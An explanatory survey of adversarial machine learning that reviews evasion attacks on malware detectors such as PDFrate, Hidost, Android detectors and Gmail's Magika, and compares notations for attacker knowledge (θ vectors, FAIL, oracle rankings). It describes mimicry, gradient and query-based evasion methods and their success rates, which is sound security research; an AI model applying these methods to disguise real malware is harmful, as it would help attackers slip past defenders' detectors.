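The attacker doesn't have the trained model in any of the scenarios. Even in FTC, the attacker has to rebuild it from the other components, and can't reproduce it exactly because PDFrate's training involves random choices.

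Šrndić and Laskov tested only the four scenarios with high feature knowledge: F, FT, FC and FTC. An attacker who doesn't know the features would have to infer them from the detector's answers, or measure how the answers change as the file changes. Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for doing either and left the other scenarios to future work.

### The attack on PDFrate

PDFrate describes each file by 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) presented the detector, and their technical report of the same year and title describes 135 of the features. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own code to measure these 135. They could change 68 of them without breaking the file, setting 35 to any value but only increasing the other 33. Even their best-informed attacker therefore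 didn't know a third of the 202 features and couldn't directly change another third.

The classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features, such as whether the file has more than a certain number of fonts, and then labels the file malicious or benign. The score is the percentage of trees that label it malicious.

PDFrate's training data were 10,000 files from the Contagio malware collection, half of them malicious. Attackers who knew the training data used the same files, except one that Šrndić and Laskov couldn't find. The others used a surrogate set of the same size, with harmless PDFs from web searches and malicious ones from VirusTotal, an online scanning service. Attackers who knew the classifier trained a random forest with PDFrate's settings, and the rest trained a support vector machine.

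Every attacker had to disguise the same 100 malicious files. Most used a mimicry attack, which changes a malicious file's features to match those of a harmless file wherever possible. For each malicious file, the attacker tried imitating 30 harmless files, scored the results on the local classifier, and sent only the best-scoring version to PDFrate.

Some attackers also used the gradient attack from 2013, including its mimicry term. That attack needs a score that changes smoothly, but a random forest's score stays the same until a feature crosses one of the trees' cut-off points, then jumps. Šrndić and Laskov therefore used the gradient attack only where the attacker had a support vector machine.

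Before the attacks, PDFrate gave 97 of the 100 files a score of 100%. The median scores afterwards were:

| Scenario | Local classifier | Data | Mimicry attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Support vector machine | Surrogate | 42% | 33–34% |
| FC | Random forest | Surrogate | 37% | Could not run |
| FT | Support vector machine | PDFrate's own | Between 28% and 42% | 29% |
| FTC | Random forest | PDFrate's own | 28% | Could not run |

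With a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the disguised files would have passed as harmless in every case except the mimicry attack in F. An operator could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but would also flag more harmless files. For the FTC attack, Šrndić and Laskov put the resulting false alarm rate at 7%.

### When the local copy is wrong

These attackers sent PDFrate only their finished files, so they had to use a local classifier to judge whether the disguise was good enough. In FC, the local scores were much too low. The disguised files had a median score of 18% on the attacker's own random forest, but 37% on PDFrate. In FTC, the two medians were 29% and 28%.

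Both this attacker and the FTC attacker picked the best of 30 versions, which tends to inflate the local score, and both used the same kind of forest, so the error must have come mainly from the surrogate data. The close match in FTC is more surprising, since the attacker's forest used only 135 of the 202 features.

The support vector machines had the same problem. The one trained on surrogate data was 99.5% accurate on similar files but 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files, where guessing would have scored 50%. It labelled more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before the attacker changed them. An attacker without PDFrate's training files could not have checked this offline.

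Having the training data therefore lowered the scores somewhat and let the attacker predict them. The prediction may be more useful to an attacker with only one chance to deliver a file, because someone who believes the score is 18% has little reason to keep working on the disguise. But an attacker could get the same warning from a few test submissions, since PDFrate reported its scores to anyone who asked. Šrndić and Laskov avoided such tests because a defender might notice them.

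### Do features matter most?

Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features contributes most to an attack's success, followed by knowing the training data. They consider knowing the exact type of classifier helpful but not crucial.

The results suggest that knowing the training data helps an attacker more than knowing the classifier. In the mimicry attack, knowing the classifier lowered the median score from 42% to 37%, and also knowing the training data lowered it to 28%. In the gradient attack, knowing the training data lowered the median score by about 5 points.

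But the choice of attack made about as much difference as either. For an attacker who knew only the features, switching from mimicry to the gradient attack lowered the median by 8 or 9 points, so the gradient attacker in F did better than the mimicry attacker in FC, who knew more. Knowing the classifier can't have hurt, because an attacker who knows that the target is a random forest can still train a support vector machine and attack that. If we give each attacker their best attack, the medians are about 34% in F and FC, 29% in FT and 28% in FTC. On this reading, knowing the classifier lowered the median by about one point at most.

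The evidence about features is much weaker, because all four attackers knew the same 135 features and the experiment included no attacker who didn't. The fall from 100% to about 34% in F shows the effect of the whole attack, which also depended on 10,000 surrogate files and a safe way to change feature values. To isolate the value of knowing the features, the researchers would have needed, for example, an attacker who knew the training data and the classifier but not the features.

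The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed with incomplete knowledge of the features. Designers who publish most of their features therefore can't rely on keeping the rest secret to protect them.

All 100 files came from PDFrate's training set. Šrndić and Laskov say this made evasion harder, because PDFrate had already learned that these files were malicious. It may also have exaggerated the value of having the training data. Attackers without those data had to disguise files unlike the malware their own classifiers had learned from, whereas a real malware author would usually be disguising something new.

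Another objection, raised in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), is that the attack exploits a flaw in PDFrate, which reads parts of a file that PDF readers skip. If the designers fixed this flaw, the attacker would know just as much about the features but would need another way to change them.

### The attacker PDFrate's designers expected

In 2012, Smutz and Stavrou tested PDFrate against a different attacker, one who knows which six features matter most to the random forest and the mean and standard deviation of each in harmless files. They gave those features random values typical of harmless files.

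Disguising only the number of fonts raised the random forest classifier's error rate from 0.14% to 12.26%, and disguising all six features raised it to 22.30%. Half of the files were harmless and unchanged, so the classifier probably missed nearly 45% of the malicious files when all six features were disguised.

Dropping the six features would have defeated this attack with little loss of accuracy, since the forest's error rate without them was only 0.29%. Smutz and Stavrou preferred to keep the features but make the forest rely on them less. They disguised some of the malicious training files in a similar way, so that the forest would learn that malware can have normal values for these features. Disguising 1% of the malicious training files cut the error rate under attack from about 26% to 1.13%, while the error rate on ordinary files rose only from 0.14% to 0.16%.

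Smutz and Stavrou concluded that their classifier resists mimicry "even with knowledge of the document features, classification method, and training set". An attacker with that knowledge is an FTC attacker in the later terms, but the attacker they simulated used only a few statistics about six features, a small part of what an FTC attacker knows.

Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt the defence, using the ten most important features in their own version of the forest. It worked well against the attack it was designed for, but the detector's accuracy fell below 10% against their mimicry attack from the FTC scenario. When they trained the forest on examples of the mimicry attack instead, it resisted that attack too.

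The defense probably failed because the disguised training files looked like ordinary malware in all but a few features. Training on them made the forest rely more on the other features, but the mimicry attack changes many of those too. Šrndić and Laskov could not attribute the success of either of their attacks to a small number of features. The gradient attack, for example, changed the same 45 features in almost every file.

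### Attacking with feedback instead of features

Two later attacks came closer to the scenarios that Šrndić and Laskov had left out. In the first, known as EvadeML, Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit files and see their scores. The attacker doesn't know the training data or the classifier and has only a rough idea of the features. The attacker guesses that the detector looks at how a PDF's objects are arranged, and so makes changes at that level.

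EvadeML makes random changes to copies of a malicious PDF, sometimes using material from harmless ones. It opens each copy in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which malware can run safely, to check that it still does what the original did. It discards the broken copies, keeps those with the lowest scores and changes them again. Each search ran for at most 20 rounds of 48 copies, and later searches could reuse sequences of changes that had worked before.

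Xu and colleagues tested this on 500 malicious PDFs and two detectors. One was the copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had published, which uses the 135 documented features. The other was Hidost, a support vector machine that checks for 6,087 paths through a PDF's structure. Hidost's designers had meant it to resist evasion, and when they tested it against the strongest mimicry attack they could conceive, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

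For each detector, EvadeML found working variants of all 500 files that escaped detection. On one desktop computer, this took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost. The researchers chose only files that worked in their sandbox and that both detectors initially caught, so the 500 files were not a random sample of malware.

These results are hard to compare with those of Šrndić and Laskov, whose attackers worked offline and could mostly only add to a file, while EvadeML could also delete and replace objects. Still, the EvadeML results undermine Šrndić and Laskov's conclusion that detectors with hand-picked features can be protected only by keeping enough of those features secret, because an attacker who gets scores can find out which changes help without learning what the features are. Xu and colleagues recommend using features that malware authors can't change without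 breaking the malware.

They also tested the files disguised to fool each detector on the other one. For 388 of the 500 malicious PDFs, a disguise that worked on Hidost also worked on PDFrate, while the reverse was true for only two. Changing a PDF's structure enough to fool Hidost also tends to change the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, but most of the changes that fool PDFrate don't affect the paths that Hidost checks. An attacker who prepares for the wrong features may therefore still evade the detector most of the time or almost never, depending on how the two sets of features are related.

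EvadeML needs the detector's scores, and Xu and colleagues thought that hiding them might make the attack infeasible. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) showed that hiding the scores would not be enough to prevent evasion. In its attack, EvadeHC, the attacker learns from the detector only whether it accepts or rejects each file, and knows nothing about its features, training data or algorithm.

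An attacker who sees only rejections can't tell which of two rejected files is closer to being accepted. Dang and colleagues solved this by counting random changes. One malicious PDF they studied stopped working as malware after an average of 42 changes, but Hidost didn't accept it until an average of 60, a gap of 18. If another series of changes has a gap of only 5, the attacker goes back to a point in that series where the malware still works and tries new changes from there. The search succeeds when the detector accepts a file that still works as malware.

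EvadeHC also evaded both detectors with all 500 files. Against Hidost, it took about five minutes per file on average, while making random changes without this guidance took 6.7 hours.

Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter and limited each search to 2,500 queries. With PDFrate's threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.35, EvadeHC succeeded with 35% of the files and EvadeML with 26%. With Hidost's threshold lowered from 0 to −0.75, EvadeHC succeeded with 62% and EvadeML with 50%. EvadeHC did better even though it received less information from the detector. Dang and colleagues suspect this is because EvadeHC also measures how close the malware is to breaking, while EvadeML's search relies mainly on the detector's score. They had switched off EvadeML's ability to reuse earlier successes, an ability their own method, EvadeHC, lacked.

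The letters F, T and C don't cover the feedback that makes these attacks work. They put the EvadeHC attacker in scenario O, with low knowledge of everything. The list that Biggio and colleagues published the same year as the PDFrate study has a separate entry for feedback, so it can distinguish this attacker from one who gets no answers at all.

### Newer tests of the same question

Researchers still treat feature knowledge as important. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), for example, cites earlier work showing that it matters for both evasion and poisoning. In *REPLICANT* (2026), McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues come closer to testing this than Šrndić and Laskov did, because their attackers sometimes have the wrong features.

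They attacked seven types of Android malware detector, each with three different feature sets. The attacker trains a program on a surrogate detector, and the program learns which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious app. It can then send each app to the real detector up to 20 times, seeing only the label. For comparison, McFadden and colleagues also took apps that had fooled the surrogate and tried them on the real detector without any further changes. The table gives the share of malicious apps that got through:

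| How the surrogate differs from the real detector | With up to 20 queries | Without further changes |
|---|---|---|
| Different training examples from the same year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Different type of classifier | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Different feature set | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 41.3% |

When the attacker could make queries, having the wrong features reduced the attacker's success by about 18 percentage points, twice as much as having the wrong type of classifier. This supports part of what Šrndić and Laskov claimed. When the attacker made no further changes, which is closer to how Šrndić and Laskov's own attackers worked, the two mistakes reduced success by nearly the same amount, and the difference is within the margin of error.

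Even here, an attacker with the wrong feature set knows some of the right features, because the three sets overlap. The smallest, with 379 features, is a subset of one with 10,000. Most of the loss came from pairings of attacker and target that included the smallest set. An attacker who trains on that set learns to make only changes that affect its 379 features, while one who attacks a classifier that uses it wastes effort on changes that don't affect them.

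The Android attacks worked just as well with data from a different year, whereas the surrogate data in the PDFrate study were a serious problem for the attacker. This may be because the Android apps all came from the same store, while the PDFs came from different sources. None of the Android attackers had the real detector's training data, so the Android study doesn't measure how much that would have helped.

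Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify an attachment's type and send it to the right malware scanner. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious PDF sent to a scanner for another file type. Google had published Magika with the same parameters Gmail was using, so anyone could have perfect knowledge of it.

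An attacker with the real parameters could fool Magika about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. An attacker who had only a copy, trained from a different random starting point, succeeded 35% of the time. But attackers could make up most of the difference by training many copies and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

Nasr and colleagues also hid which parts of a file the network reads, which is similar to hiding some of its features. This made the attack harder still, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 copies of the network with different guesses about those parts could raise the success rate above 90%.

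The most effective defence scrambled the bytes with a secret encryption key before the network read them. Even an attacker with 512 copies then needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has since deployed this defence in Gmail. In 2008, Barreno asked whether hiding some information about a classifier could protect it as a key protects a cipher. Here, the secret key gives partial protection. It makes copies less useful, but an attacker who can test files on the real system does better than one who relies on copies.

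PDF detectors have changed less. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* that most research still builds on the features of PDFrate and Hidost, and that attempts to train these detectors to resist attacks have led to many more false alarms. One such detector wrongly flagged 4.96% of harmless files. Liu and colleagues instead use a language model to represent each object in a PDF and a graph to represent the links between objects. Their detector caught every file produced by the strongest attacks they tried and wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless files.

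A good result against known attacks can be misleading, as it was for PDFrate in 2012. *Phantomware* (2026) criticises the evaluation of another malware detector, EXE-scanner, for using the same attacks in testing as in training. McFadden and colleagues measured how much the choice of test attack can matter. Android detectors trained to resist an older attack let through 35.6% of malicious apps disguised by that attack, but 62.4% of those disguised by a new one. Detectors trained on the new attack let through only 16.3% and 9.9%, respectively. But in a separate test, when the attacker had twice as many pieces of harmless code to choose from as the defender had used in training, the new attack's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.

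## The knowledge vector and the tiers made from it

Šrndić and Laskov described their attackers with three letters, and Biggio and colleagues used a list of five items. A more compact notation followed. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field that appeared in a journal in 2018, write an attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w).

D is the training data, X is the feature set, f is the learning algorithm, and w is the parameters and hyperparameters. A hat on a letter means the attacker has only limited knowledge of that component. For example, D̂ is surrogate data, and ŵ is the weights an attacker gets by training a copy of the classifier on that data.

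Biggio and Roli name four cases. The last column applies them to the toy spam filter:

| Case | Vector | What the spammer has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (PK), white-box | (D, X, f, w) | The department's mail, the four words, the learning algorithm and the weights |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (LK-SD), gray-box | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The four words, the learning algorithm and another department's mail |
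| Limited knowledge with surrogate learners (LK-SL), gray-box | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The four words and another department's mail |
| Zero knowledge (ZK), black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Another department's mail and a guess at which words count |

The limited-knowledge attacker in the 2013 PDF experiment is an LK-SD attacker. An LK-SL attacker also has to guess what kind of classifier to train.

Biggio and Roli also use LK-SL for attackers who know the algorithm but find it too hard to compute an attack against it, and so compute the attack against a different model. Someone who knows that PDFrate is a random forest might still train a support vector machine, because the gradient attack needs a smooth score. The f in this attacker's knowledge vector gets a hat even though the attacker knows f, so the hats sometimes describe what attackers use instead of what they know.

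Other researchers have adopted the notation. *FRAUDability* (2023), for example, describes an attacker who trains a surrogate fraud detector on data from a similar store or platform. It writes the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D̂, X, f, ŵ), where the hats mark the components the attacker has to estimate.

### How the vector developed

The notation developed from earlier papers by Biggio and Roli's group at the University of Cagliari. Its first version could express degrees of uncertainty, which the final one can't.

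It appears in work by Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* Clustering algorithms sort unlabelled items, such as newly collected malware, into groups of similar ones. The paper defines a knowledge space Θ, in which each element θ describes one possible target, including its data, algorithm and settings. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows that the target is θ₀ = (D, f, …). An attacker who isn't sure has a probability distribution μ over the possible targets, and looks for the attack that works best on average:

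maximise E[g(A′; θ)], with θ drawn from μ.

Here A′ is the set of samples that the attacker adds to the data, and g measures how well they achieve the attacker's goal. The entropy of μ measures the attacker's uncertainty and is zero for perfect knowledge.

The same idea works for evasion. Suppose a spammer thinks the toy filter is equally likely to have the real weights or those of the copy trained on another department's mail, so the entropy is one bit. The spammer wants to send "free prize" and can make two edits. Misspelling "prize" and adding "thesis" is one of the best attacks on the copy, but it leaves a score of 1.0 on the real filter. A spammer who averages over both possibilities would misspell "free" and "prize" instead, because this brings the score down to 0 on either filter.

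Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, kept the distribution and called θ a parameter vector. They attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour, and found that adding 3% poisoning samples could ruin the groups. But both papers work out attacks only for perfect knowledge, where there is nothing to average over, so they don't show how an uncertain attacker would choose μ or how much the uncertainty would reduce the damage.

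*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) already uses the hat. The paper studies attacks on algorithms that choose which features a classifier will use. It writes perfect knowledge as (D, X, h, L), where h is the selection algorithm and L is the criterion it uses to compare sets of features. Limited knowledge is (D̂, X, h, L). The attacker plans the attack on D̂ as if it were the real data, and the researchers then test it on a system trained on D. Planning with a single estimate is much simpler than averaging over every possible target, but it ignores how wrong the estimate might be.

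*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) uses a vector of up to three components to describe five attackers on Drebin, an Android malware detector, in order of increasing knowledge:

- One attacker submits malware unchanged, and has the empty vector θ =.
- Another runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool for disguising an app's code, without knowing anything about the detector. This attacker also has θ =.
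- A mimicry attacker has surrogate data and the features, or (D̂, X). They estimate each feature's weight as the share of malware that has it minus the share of harmless apps that do.
- A limited-knowledge attacker also knows the learning algorithm and trains a surrogate classifier, giving (D̂, X, f̂).
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has (D, X, f), where f is the trained classifier.

In this version, a component can be missing as well as estimated. The DexGuard attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses, so the vector leaves that component out. *Wild Patterns* always includes every component, with or without a hat, so its notation doesn't distinguish an attacker who knows nothing about a component from one who has a good estimate of it.

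The vector had four parts by August 2017, when *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) used the names LK-SD and LK-SL. Its LK-SL attacker knows the training data, perhaps because the data are public, but not the learning algorithm. In the letters of *Wild Patterns*, this is (D, X, f̂, ŵ). *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (October 2017) defines LK-SL the same way but calls limited knowledge "black-box". In December, Biggio and Roli changed D to D̂ and called limited knowledge "gray-box".

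The name LK-SL therefore refers to two different attackers. In August, the LK-SL attacker knew the data but not the algorithm, and the LK-SD attacker knew the algorithm but not the data, so they could not be ranked by how much they knew. From December, the LK-SL attacker knows neither the data nor the algorithm, and so knows strictly less than the LK-SD attacker.

### What the vector leaves out

Feedback was the fifth item on the earlier list but is not in the vector. The 2013 clustering paper had already dropped it, perhaps because clustering has no separate stage at which the system labels new inputs. When the group returned to classifiers, they still left feedback out of the vector and mentioned it only in the text. Biggio and Roli say that an attacker with limited knowledge may get labels from the classifier, and the black-box attacks they discuss depend on labels or scores.

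As a result, different attackers can have the same vector. A spammer who knows the toy filter's words and learning algorithm starts with (D̂, X, f, ŵ), whether the filter returns scores, labels or nothing. The spammer can work out every weight with only five messages if the filter returns scores, but if it returns nothing, the accuracy of the estimated weights depends on how closely the surrogate mail resembles the real training data.

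In the Android tests by McFadden and colleagues, some attackers had the wrong features, type of classifier and training year, but could make up to 20 queries per app. They did better than attackers who lacked only the training examples but got no feedback, even though the vector ranks them lower.

A hat also doesn't indicate how much the attacker knows. In the PDFrate experiments, every attacker knew 135 of the 202 features. Strictly, this is limited knowledge, so X should have a hat. The attacker in scenario F, who also lacked the training data and the classifier, would then have four hats and count as a zero-knowledge attacker, like an EvadeHC attacker who knows none of the features. If we decide that two-thirds of the features is close enough to full knowledge and remove the hat from X, the attacker in F becomes an LK-SL attacker.

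Each of the four components may or may not have a hat, so there are sixteen possible patterns. Biggio and Roli name only four of them, those with zero, two, three and four hats. They allow for other kinds of limited knowledge, but authors who use only the four names can't describe several of the attackers in the literature.

One of these is the group's original attacker with perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues gave this attacker the trained model but not the training data, so its vector in the later notation is (D̂, X, f, w), which doesn't count as perfect knowledge. A spammer who has read SpamAssassin's published default scores is in much the same position. Šrndić and Laskov's best-informed attacker had to retrain the classifier, so its vector is (D, X, f, ŵ) if we count the features as known, and this pattern also has no name.

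### What a zero-knowledge attacker still knows

Biggio and Roli were responding to claims that attackers who can query a classifier can succeed without substantial knowledge of its features, algorithm or training data. They objected that such an attacker still knows what the classifier is for. For example, someone attacking a network that tells animals apart knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its features are pixels.

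The attacker also needs some idea of which changes could affect the result. For example, some malware detectors run a program and monitor what it does. Adding code that never runs can't change such a detector's output, so an attacker learns nothing by trying it. Biggio and Roli therefore represent even a zero-knowledge attacker's knowledge as four estimates, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

Two months later, *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) dropped this qualification, describing a zero-knowledge adversary as one who "knows nothing about the model" before developing the attack. A designer who takes this literally might test a detector against random changes and conclude that it resists black-box attacks. Such a test would leave out the kind of knowledge EvadeML's attacker had, which was a guess that PDF detectors use the arrangement of a file's objects. Some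 papers also use "zero-knowledge" for attackers who are unaware of a defence, which has caused further confusion.

### Do the tiers rank attackers?

The four named cases form a ranking, because each attacker knows every component that the next one knows and at least one more. The same rule gives only a partial order when applied to all sixteen patterns. It ranks 65 of the 120 possible pairs and can't rank the other 55.

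Suppose two spammers both know the toy filter's words and learning algorithm. One also has the department's mail but not the weights, written (D, X, f, ŵ), and the other has the weights but not the mail, written (D̂, X, f, w). Each knows something the other doesn't, and both vectors have one hat, so counting hats doesn't show which spammer knows more.

The spammer with the weights is at least as well equipped to evade the current filter, since they can already compute the best attack. But if the department retrains the filter on its old mail plus a month of new mail, those weights will be out of date. The spammer with the old mail has most of the new training data and can probably estimate the new weights better. So which spammer is the greater threat depends on when they attack. It also depends on their goal, since a spammer who wants to poison the training data needs to predict how the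 filter will learn.

The components also depend on each other, which a list of separate entries can't show. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need the training data for evasion, so the patterns (D, X, f, w) and (D̂, X, f, w) are equally useful there, though the rule ranks one above the other.

If the attacker can reproduce the weights by repeating the training, (D, X, f, ŵ) is as good as perfect knowledge. But the attacker also needs the hyperparameters, which Biggio and Roli group with the weights under w, and random choices during training make the weights harder to reproduce.

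Even when the rule ranks two attackers, it doesn't show how far apart they are. In the 2013 experiment on PDFs, having only a copy of the linear detector hardly hindered the attack. With Google's Magika, however, a single copy was much less useful than the real parameters.

### The FAIL model: knowledge by degrees

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that the terms white-box and black-box are too rigid for real systems. A commercial malware detector might have a public design, private training data, and a mix of known features, such as system calls, and secret ones, such as a file's reputation. They also found that papers use the terms inconsistently. In one paper the black-box attacker knows all the features, while in Xu and colleagues' paper the black-box attacker has only the raw files.

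They describe attackers along four dimensions:

- Features: which features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Knowledge of features and training data is now a matter of degree. We can say that the PDFrate attacker reads two-thirds of the features and changes one-third, without deciding whether this counts as high or low knowledge.

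Leverage is a capability, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli kept capability separate from knowledge. Suciu and colleagues include leverage because features that the attacker can read but not change may cancel out the effect of those the attacker can change. They have no separate dimension for the parameters, which they count as part of the algorithm. They treat examples labelled through queries as instances, and the maximum number of queries as a limit on the attacker's budget.

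They used the model to check what earlier papers had assumed. Several well-known attacks on image classifiers required the attacker to see and change every pixel, but the papers didn't say so. The August 2017 poisoning paper did state that its attacker knew all the features, but it never tested an attacker who knew only some of them.

Suciu and colleagues then weakened attackers along one dimension at a time. In one experiment, the attacker evaded a neural network that reads handwritten digits, with 100 attempts in each setting. In another, the attacker poisoned Drebin's training data with harmless-looking apps so that it would pass one particular malicious app. This used 1,717 attacks. The table gives the share that worked on the real classifier:

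| What the attacker lacks | Evading the digit classifier | Poisoning Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10–20% | 33–35% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 21–29% |
| The ability to change some features | 4–80% | 32% |

They conclude that keeping features secret is the most promising of the defences they compared. The Drebin results support this fairly well. An attacker who knew everything except 40% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, while one who knew all the features but had only 10% of the training data succeeded 27% of the time. This is better evidence than the PDFrate study, where every attacker knew the same features. But it is hard to say whether hiding 40% of the features is a larger or smaller handicap than hiding 90% of the data, so the ranking may depend on the amounts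 chosen.

The evasion results are harder to interpret. The attacker with full knowledge appears to have attacked the real network, since their success rate was identical on their own model and on the target. The attacker with 70% of the training data had to attack a copy and succeeded only 18% of the time, a drop of 62 points that combines the effects of missing data and missing weights. Testing a copy trained on all the data would have separated these effects, but nothing prompts researchers to run that test when the threat model has no separate entry for the parameters.

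Missing features also made attackers overconfident. In the digit experiment, attackers who couldn't see the edges of the images succeeded 67% and 86% of the time on their own copies of the network, but at most 7% of the time on the real one. An attacker with only 20% of Drebin's features expected 79% of attacks to work, but 3% did. The attackers on PDFrate also overestimated their success when their training data were wrong.

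The results for architecture conflict with earlier work by Papernot and colleagues, who found that attacks carried over well between neural networks whatever their design. Suciu and colleagues attribute that success to how the earlier attacker built a training set. Neither attacker had the target's parameters, but only the earlier one got feedback from the target, by creating artificial examples and using the target to label them. This brought the earlier attacker's copy closer to the target.

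Suciu and colleagues also report that success "may not be monotonic in terms of knowledge levels". When they poisoned a classifier of small photographs, 76% of the attacks prepared with 70% of the training data would have worked, compared with 74% of those prepared with all of it. This is a difference of two attacks on 100 target images and could easily be chance. Attackers can always ignore extra knowledge, but a particular method can do worse with it. A ranking by knowledge therefore at best compares the strongest attacks available to each attacker.

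The same experiment gives another reason not to treat knowing the data and training procedure as equivalent to knowing the weights. Even with full knowledge, the attacker expected to succeed 78% of the time but succeeded 70%. Suciu and colleagues traced the difference to the training software, which processed examples in a different order on each run and so produced slightly different parameters.

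### Ranking knowledge by what an attacker can compute from it

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) use ideas from cryptography and order theory to define when one kind of knowledge outranks another. They represent each kind as an oracle, which returns information when the attacker queries it. One oracle dominates a second if an efficient program could turn the first oracle's answers into the second's.

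For knowledge of the model, they consider the parameters, the exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, and the scores or labels that the model returns. Feedback is therefore part of the attacker's knowledge again, along with the number of queries remaining. They prove three main relations:

- The parameters dominate the scores and architecture combined, because an attacker with the parameters can run the model. The reverse isn't generally true, because infinitely many sets of parameters can fit any finite number of scores.
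- Scores dominate labels, because the label follows from the scores. The reverse is false, because two models can agree on every label but give some input different scores.
- The exact architecture dominates a list of possible architectures, because an attacker with only the list can't tell which entry is right.

In their proof, Fenaux and Kerschbaum mention an exception to the first relation. With enough scores, an attacker can solve for the parameters of a linear model such as the toy filter, so scores are as useful as weights to a spammer who knows the features. The ranking of two kinds of knowledge therefore depends on the type of classifier, and the general rule does not hold for the linear spam filters of the early papers.

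This approach could also handle the links between data and parameters. Training is a computation, so an attacker with the training data, the exact procedure and its random choices could compute the parameters. But Fenaux and Kerschbaum draw separate diagrams for knowledge of the model, data, training and defences, and compare attackers only within each diagram. They therefore don't rank a spammer who has the mail against one who has the weights.

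The diagrams also leave some pairs unranked. An attacker might have the real training data, other data from the same distribution, or data from elsewhere. Having two of these is better than having only one of those two, but the diagram doesn't rank the three against each other.

The framework has no category for knowledge of features, because an attacker on an image classifier already knows that the features are pixels. Applying it to spam or PDF detectors would require adding one. Unlike the vector θ, the framework has a category for knowledge of defences, though none of the collected papers used such knowledge.

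Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, mostly from 2022 and later, and selected 20 for closer study. They compared the success rates that these papers reported on standard image collections. For ImageNet classifiers with no defence, the averages were:

| What the attacker has | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Labels from queries | 99.5% |
| Scores from queries | 98.5% |
| Parameters, in some cases with data | 96–100% |
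| Training data, training procedure and a list of possible architectures, but no queries | 72–93% |

The last row leaves out one attack that succeeded 19% of the time, because it had few results. All the rates include images that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack, which were about a quarter of the images for the models where this was known.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that the value of each kind of information depends on what else the attacker has. Training data add little for an attacker who has the model's parameters, but seem crucial for one who has to build a copy of the model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an attack prepared on the training data succeeded 92.6% of the time, while one prepared on unrelated data succeeded 47.2%. These results fit the argument that the components can't be valued separately, though the two attacks used different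 methods and the second was tested on only one custom model.

The comparison across papers has similar problems. The three attacks in the last row of the table used the same kinds of information, but their success rates differed by 21 points. They also targeted different networks and followed different rules about how much of an image they could change. The best attack's success rate was within 7 points of 100%, so the choice of method and test may have mattered more than access to the parameters.

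Fenaux and Kerschbaum report that, against defended classifiers, an attack using copies did about as well as attacks using the parameters. They give its average success rate as 47.5%, but the five results they list average 42.5%. Against one of the five models, it succeeded only 21.6% of the time. The attacks using the parameters averaged about 42%, but on a different set of defended models.

Their survey also found that most attacks based on copies of the classifier built them with the defender's own training procedure. The papers took this for granted and didn't list it as part of the attacker's knowledge. A reader would assume that these attackers had only an estimate of the training procedure (f̂), when the experiments had given them the real one (f).

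## Two meanings of zero knowledge

Biggio and Roli's zero-knowledge attacker has to estimate everything about the classifier. Seven months earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had used the same term for an attacker who has the classifier but doesn't know about a defence that protects it. An attacker with zero knowledge in Carlini and Wagner's sense can therefore have perfect knowledge in Biggio and Roli's.

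### Attackers who don't know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner studied neural networks that classify images. An attacker can make such a network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Attempts to make networks label these images correctly had mostly failed by 2017, so some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. Their systems have a network F that labels images and a detector D that looks for signs of tampering. A successful attack has to make F mislabel an image without D detecting the change.

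Carlini and Wagner define three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker prepares the attack on F alone and doesn't know that D is there.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and tries to fool F and D at the same time.

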